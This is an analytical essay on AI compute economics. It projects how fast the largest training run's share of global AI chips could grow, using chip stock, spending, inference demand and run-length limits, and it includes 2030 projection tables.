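Training a model of a given size also gets easier each year. GPT-4's cluster, about 7,900 H100e, made up 1.6% of the running stock in 2022, so about 60 such runs could have taken place at once. By September 2026 the same number of H100e made up 0.02% of the stock, enough for more than 4,000 simultaneous runs. The 1/s limit applies only to runs as large as the record, and a developer doesn't have to match the record to compete. GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's fleet was growing quickly.

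Developers who follow the leaders can also run fewer experiments. Epoch AI argues that because most research computing goes toward finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Open-weight models spread those results further. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year.

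This argument is weaker if a large fleet gives a developer advantages that others can't copy from its finished models. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will use 35% of its computing capacity for research experiments in late 2027, 22% for generating training data and 6% for running AI researchers. Followers could still copy the models it released, but the company might keep its best ones for its own research. Its advantage would then depend on its share of the world's chips, even though all its training runs together would use only a fifth of its fleet.

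## How far the share can rise before it limits the growth of runs

Once the largest run's share of the stock reaches a ceiling, the number of chips in a run can grow only as fast as the stock does. If the share grows at a constant rate until then, the earlier formula for the time until a run needs every chip also works for a lower ceiling:

years to a ceiling = ln(ceiling ÷ present share) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the share)

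A share of 2%, which is within the plausible range for early 2026, would reach an illustrative ceiling of 20% in 5.7 years if it grew 1.5× a year, or in 30 years if it grew 1.08× a year. The table gives the number of years for other growth rates and ceilings, also starting from 2%.

| Yearly growth of the share | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08× | 21 | 30 | 39 |
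| 1.2× | 8.8 | 13 | 16 |
| 1.5× | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 2× | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the two shares. If the share grows 1.5× a year, starting from 1% instead of 3% adds only 2.7 years. When growth is slow, the logarithm of the annual growth factor is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any error. If the share grew 4% a year instead of 8%, the wait would be 59 years instead of 30.

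The share's growth rate is the least certain input. Trends up to 2025 imply growth of 8% a year if runs keep getting longer and about 50% if they don't. The margin of error includes zero growth, in which case the share would never reach the ceiling. The central estimates of the share for individual runs fell from 2.7% for Grok 4 to 1.5% in early 2026.

The 20% ceiling is a judgement too. The largest run's share is limited by how much of the world's capacity one developer can get, because a run has to fit inside one developer's fleet. At the end of 2025, no developer had more than about 11% of the running stock. A run could reach a 20% share if, for example, its developer had 40% of the world's chips and used half of them for it.

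### The developers' headroom

Headroom is the part of the existing chip stock that frontier developers don't yet use but could take over. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025, depending on how long chips take to come into use. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add as much as 5 percentage points. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta had roughly 15% between them, so the five developers probably had less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had 15–20%, and Epoch AI's later estimates of their fleets put the two companies at 18%.

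Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly this headroom could disappear. If the two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own every year, as OpenAI had been doing, while the world's stock triples, their share would grow by a third each year. It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

The same assumptions determine how many of the world's new chips the two companies would need, if they took over no old ones:

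| Year | Their share at the end of the year | Part of that year's new chips they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year they would need 126% of the new chips, so they would have to slow down well before then, unless almost every other buyer dropped out. If the growth were spread across all five developers, their combined share would rise from 38% at the end of 2025 to 80% in 2.6 years.

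The first year of the illustration looks realistic. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026) that about a third of the capacity coming online in 2026 was for Anthropic and OpenAI. If the running stock grows from 16 million to 42 million H100e during the year, a third of the increase is 8.7 million, which would raise their share from 18% to about 28%. But a constant third of new chips would never raise their share above a third. To reach "most of the world's compute", they would have to keep outbidding other buyers for a larger part of each year's production.

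Developers also can't use all of the stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. If American developers can't use the chips in China, a run that took 80% of the world's capacity would need almost nine-tenths of the capacity available to them.

### What continued growth would cost

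While there is headroom, a developer can grow by outbidding other users for existing chips, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Without headroom, the leading developers as a group can grow only when chipmakers produce more. One of them could still take capacity from another, but their combined capacity would grow at the same rate as the total stock of chips.

Once their share can rise no further, the largest runs can keep growing 4× a year only if the whole stock of AI computing capacity also grows 4× a year. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of the world's economic output and 3% of US GDP. It estimates that chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, spending would have to grow about 3.1× a year for the computing capacity of chips sold to grow 4×. Starting from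 $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach $29 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of the world's present output. Epoch AI more cautiously describes the requirement as "more than doubling" spending every year, and thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

Patel expects much lower spending, at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. Spending would then grow about 1.4× a year, or 1.8× after allowing for better chips. If that continued, the stock's growth would eventually settle at about 1.8× a year. Runs could grow no faster than that if their share of the stock, length and utilisation stayed fixed.

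More money may not produce more chips quickly, either. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) treat the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, as the limit on chip production.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic. It argues that the trends in computing, investment and energy can all continue until 2030, and that the most likely causes of a break are shortages of chips or power, changes in investor sentiment or regulation, and AI taking over much of AI research. The two analyses are compatible if the share has room to rise for most of the decade, because the leading developers can then keep growing faster than the industry.

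### What OpenAI and Anthropic are spending

Based on figures from late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be still growing faster than the industry. According to You, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending grew about 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI and 2.5× for the capacity of the chips sold worldwide.

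Spending may overstate the growth in chips, though. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic says these commitments cost significantly more than comparable long-term contracts. Rental prices for AI chips had also risen about 30% in 2026 by the time of Epoch AI's May analysis.

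Anthropic paid an estimated $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. At that price, $9.9 billion would rent 2.3 million H100e for the quarter, or about 8% of the running stock. If Anthropic's fleet had instead grown 4× a year since the end of 2025, it would have averaged 2.8 million H100e, or almost 10% of the stock, at a price of about $1.60. The expensive short-term contracts make the lower share more plausible, while the falling cost of newer chips supports the higher one. Anthropic's share was 7.4% at the end of 2025, so it may have grown by anything from a few percent to about 30% in relative terms.

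Anthropic's spending commitments for later years are large, but they fall far short of fourfold annual growth. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of it due before the end of 2030. Spending that started at $40 billion a year and grew 1.5× a year would total roughly $448 billion by then. At 4× a year, it would total about $10 trillion. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but its commitments so far imply much slower growth than it has had recently.

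Investors may be willing to fund much more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults.

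Revenue eventually has to keep up with spending on computing. Dina reports that computing costs equaled 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. Anthropic warned investors that meeting its obligations would require significant revenue growth and that much of its revenue isn't under long-term contract.

### Other uses of the same chips

A developer's largest run competes for chips with the developer's own experiments and customers, and the developer as a whole competes for them with other companies that use AI chips. Google's cloud business uses about half of the company's AI computing, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Meta credits better recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching Instagram videos, so it has a strong reason to keep using those chips this way.

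Demand for inference may be growing fastest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's chips could generate if they all ran the same model. The estimate is based on a hypothetical case in which Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, runs on every GB200 and GB300 that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's capacity.

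Inference has two stages. The chips first process the whole input at once, which mostly takes arithmetic. They then generate the output one token at a time, and for each token they have to fetch the model's weights and the stored context from memory, so memory speed becomes the limit. Epoch AI calculated the time for both stages and adjusted its model to fit 111 benchmark tests. The results depend heavily on the length of the request:

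| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

This capacity grows about 3.4× a year, while the number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about 10× a year. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, particularly for coding agents, which work with long inputs.

It is much less clear when demand will overtake capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion input and output tokens a second. If eight-ninths of those are input, the output is about 560 million tokens a second, less than 3% of the capacity for short requests. If demand grows 10× a year and capacity 3.4×, demand would overtake capacity in a little over three years. Epoch AI's estimate for software engineers implies a much earlier date. If everyone who uses AI daily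 used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times the capacity for long requests.

Newer chips could delay the shortage. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents has recently grown much faster than arithmetic speed. But the leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so each token takes more computing. Nobody outside the companies knows the mix of small and large models behind the totals.

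If inference is profitable and chips are scarce, a training run costs the developer more in lost sales than the rent on its chips. Patel puts the cost of computing at $10–15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. If these are annual figures, $50 million is about $6 per H100e-hour, at roughly 945 H100e per megawatt. A 100-day run on 300,000 H100e would then displace up to $4.3 billion in sales, compared with $1.4 billion in rent at $2 an hour. The loss would be smaller if the developer had more chips than it needed to serve its customers.

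These sales also pay for more chips, so inference limits the size of runs in the short term but helps finance them later. Patel expects the leading companies to shift computing from inference to research and development. That doesn't necessarily mean larger runs, since experiments use most research computing. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026.

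Agents could create very large demand for computing capacity. Li and Bye estimate that the AI chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models. If there is enough paid work for those agents, a developer would need a very good reason to use 20% of the world's chips for one training run.

### The limit on run length

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, but a very long run produces a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* calculates the limit on run length with a model in which a developer must finish training by a fixed deadline and chooses when to start.

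In the simplest version, a run of T years has to use the chips and methods that existed when it began. If these improve by a factor of g each year, then

useful work by the deadline ∝ T × g^(−T)

The useful work is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln(g). In Epoch AI's central estimates, computing per dollar improves 1.35× a year and algorithms improve 3×, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because algorithms could be improving anywhere from 2× to 6× a year.

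The limit on the length of a training run depends on which improvements Epoch AI's model includes. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, an essay that disputes the limit, lists versions of the model with limits from 5.4 to 42.6 months. If only hardware improves, the limit is about 42 months. A growing budget shortens it, because a developer who waits can buy more chips as well as better ones.

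All of these versions assume that the developer can't upgrade during the run, but a developer can add newer chips partway through or continue training an existing model with better methods. Both reduce the disadvantage of a long run. Even so, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that runs rarely exceed six months, since no developer wants to release a model that is already out of date.

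If run length keeps growing 1.4× a year, Epoch AI expects it to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. A separate Epoch AI analysis assumes a one-year limit and expects run length to reach it in March 2029. If the largest run of early 2026 took 100 days, run length would not reach 8.6 months until early 2029 at that growth rate. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months would let developers perform 2.6 times as much computation without using more chips at once.

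After that, the chips have to provide the growth that longer runs used to provide. Suppose that FLOP grow 5× a year, the stock grows 2.5× and utilisation stays constant:

- **While runs get longer:** 5 ÷ (1.4 × 2.5) = 1.43, so the share grows 43% a year
- **Once they stop:** 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2, so the share doubles every year

The share takes 6.5 years to go from 2% to 20% at the first rate and 3.3 years at the second. A forecast should use the first rate while runs are getting longer and the second after they stop. If runs stopped getting longer in May 2027, the share would rise from 1.5% in March 2026 to 2.3% in May 2027 and 20% in mid-2030. If they stopped in March 2029 instead, it would reach 20% in the spring of 2031, less than a year later.

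The assumption that FLOP grow 5× a year makes a much bigger difference. Between Grok 4 and the central estimate for early 2026, the training compute of the largest run only doubled over about 11 months. At that pace the share would fall even if runs stopped getting longer, because the stock of computing capacity would grow faster than the largest run's training compute.

### Projections for 2030

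Several projections for 2030 give the size of the largest machine or run but not its share of the world's AI computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues extended the trend in AI supercomputers to project that the largest one in 2030 would have 2 million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and be about as fast as 20 million H100s. Developers are ahead of that trend so far, since it implied about 0.9 million H100e for November 2026, when Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.5 million.

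In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI judged that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a run of that size would need about 22 million H100e if it lasted 8.6 months, or 58 million if it lasted 100 days.

A third projection extends the 5× trend from the central estimate for early 2026, 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. By mid-2030 the largest run would need 9.4 × 10^29 FLOP, or 104 million H100e for 8.6 months.

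The share in each case depends on how fast the stock grows from the 33 million H100e running in September 2026. The column headings give the yearly growth and the resulting stock in mid-2030.

| Projection | H100e | 2.5× (1.0 billion) | 2× (440 million) | 1.5× (150 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest machine, Pilz and colleagues | 20 million | 2.0% | 4.5% | 13% |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 8.6 months | 22 million | 2.2% | 5.0% | 15% |
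| 5× trend, 8.6-month run | 104 million | 10% | 23% | 69% |

The first two projections imply shares close to recent ones if the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5× a year, and they wouldn't strain supply unless that growth slowed a lot. The 5× trend would require a share several times larger than any on record, even if the stock grew rapidly. If spending grows as Patel expects, the 2× column is probably the most realistic of the three, and the 5× trend would then reach the illustrative 20% ceiling just before mid-2030. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the chips needed for both runs, which would delay reaching the ceiling by a year if the share were doubling annually.

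Power estimates give a similar range. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute reportedly projected that the largest run of 2030 would use 4–16 gigawatts, compared with more than 100 gigawatts for AI worldwide. At exactly 100 gigawatts, the run's share would be 4–16%.

The worldwide figure now looks low. AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, so the data centres that house them needed about 20 gigawatts. If data-centre demand grew only 1.5× a year, it would exceed 150 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the run's share of that power would be about 3–11%. Its share of computing capacity would be somewhat higher if it used the newest, most efficient chips.

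### How runs could grow at the ceiling

If the share reached a ceiling, training runs would keep growing, but more slowly. Epoch AI makes this point about the leading developers' headroom, and sees no reason to expect a "wall" in AI progress in 2029 if their computing capacity starts to grow more slowly. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

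Suppose the stock has been growing 2.5× a year, so that the latest year's sales make up 60% of it. Spending then stops growing, but a dollar still buys 30% more computing each year. If no chips retire, the stock grows as follows:

| Year after spending levels off | Growth of the stock that year | Stock compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.78× | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.57× | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.47× | 4.1 |
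| 4 | 1.42× | 5.8 |

A run that used a constant 20% of the stock would have almost six times as many chips (in H100e) after four years, but at the recent rate of 5× a year, training compute would grow 625-fold in the same time.

Better algorithms would make up part of the difference. If algorithms improve 3× a year, Epoch AI's central estimate, the effective compute of the largest run would still grow about 4.3× in the fourth year, compared with 15× when its FLOP grow 5×. But that estimate comes from a period when developers' computing was growing quickly and they used much of it for the experiments that produced better algorithms. If computing for experiments also grew more slowly, algorithmic progress might slow too.
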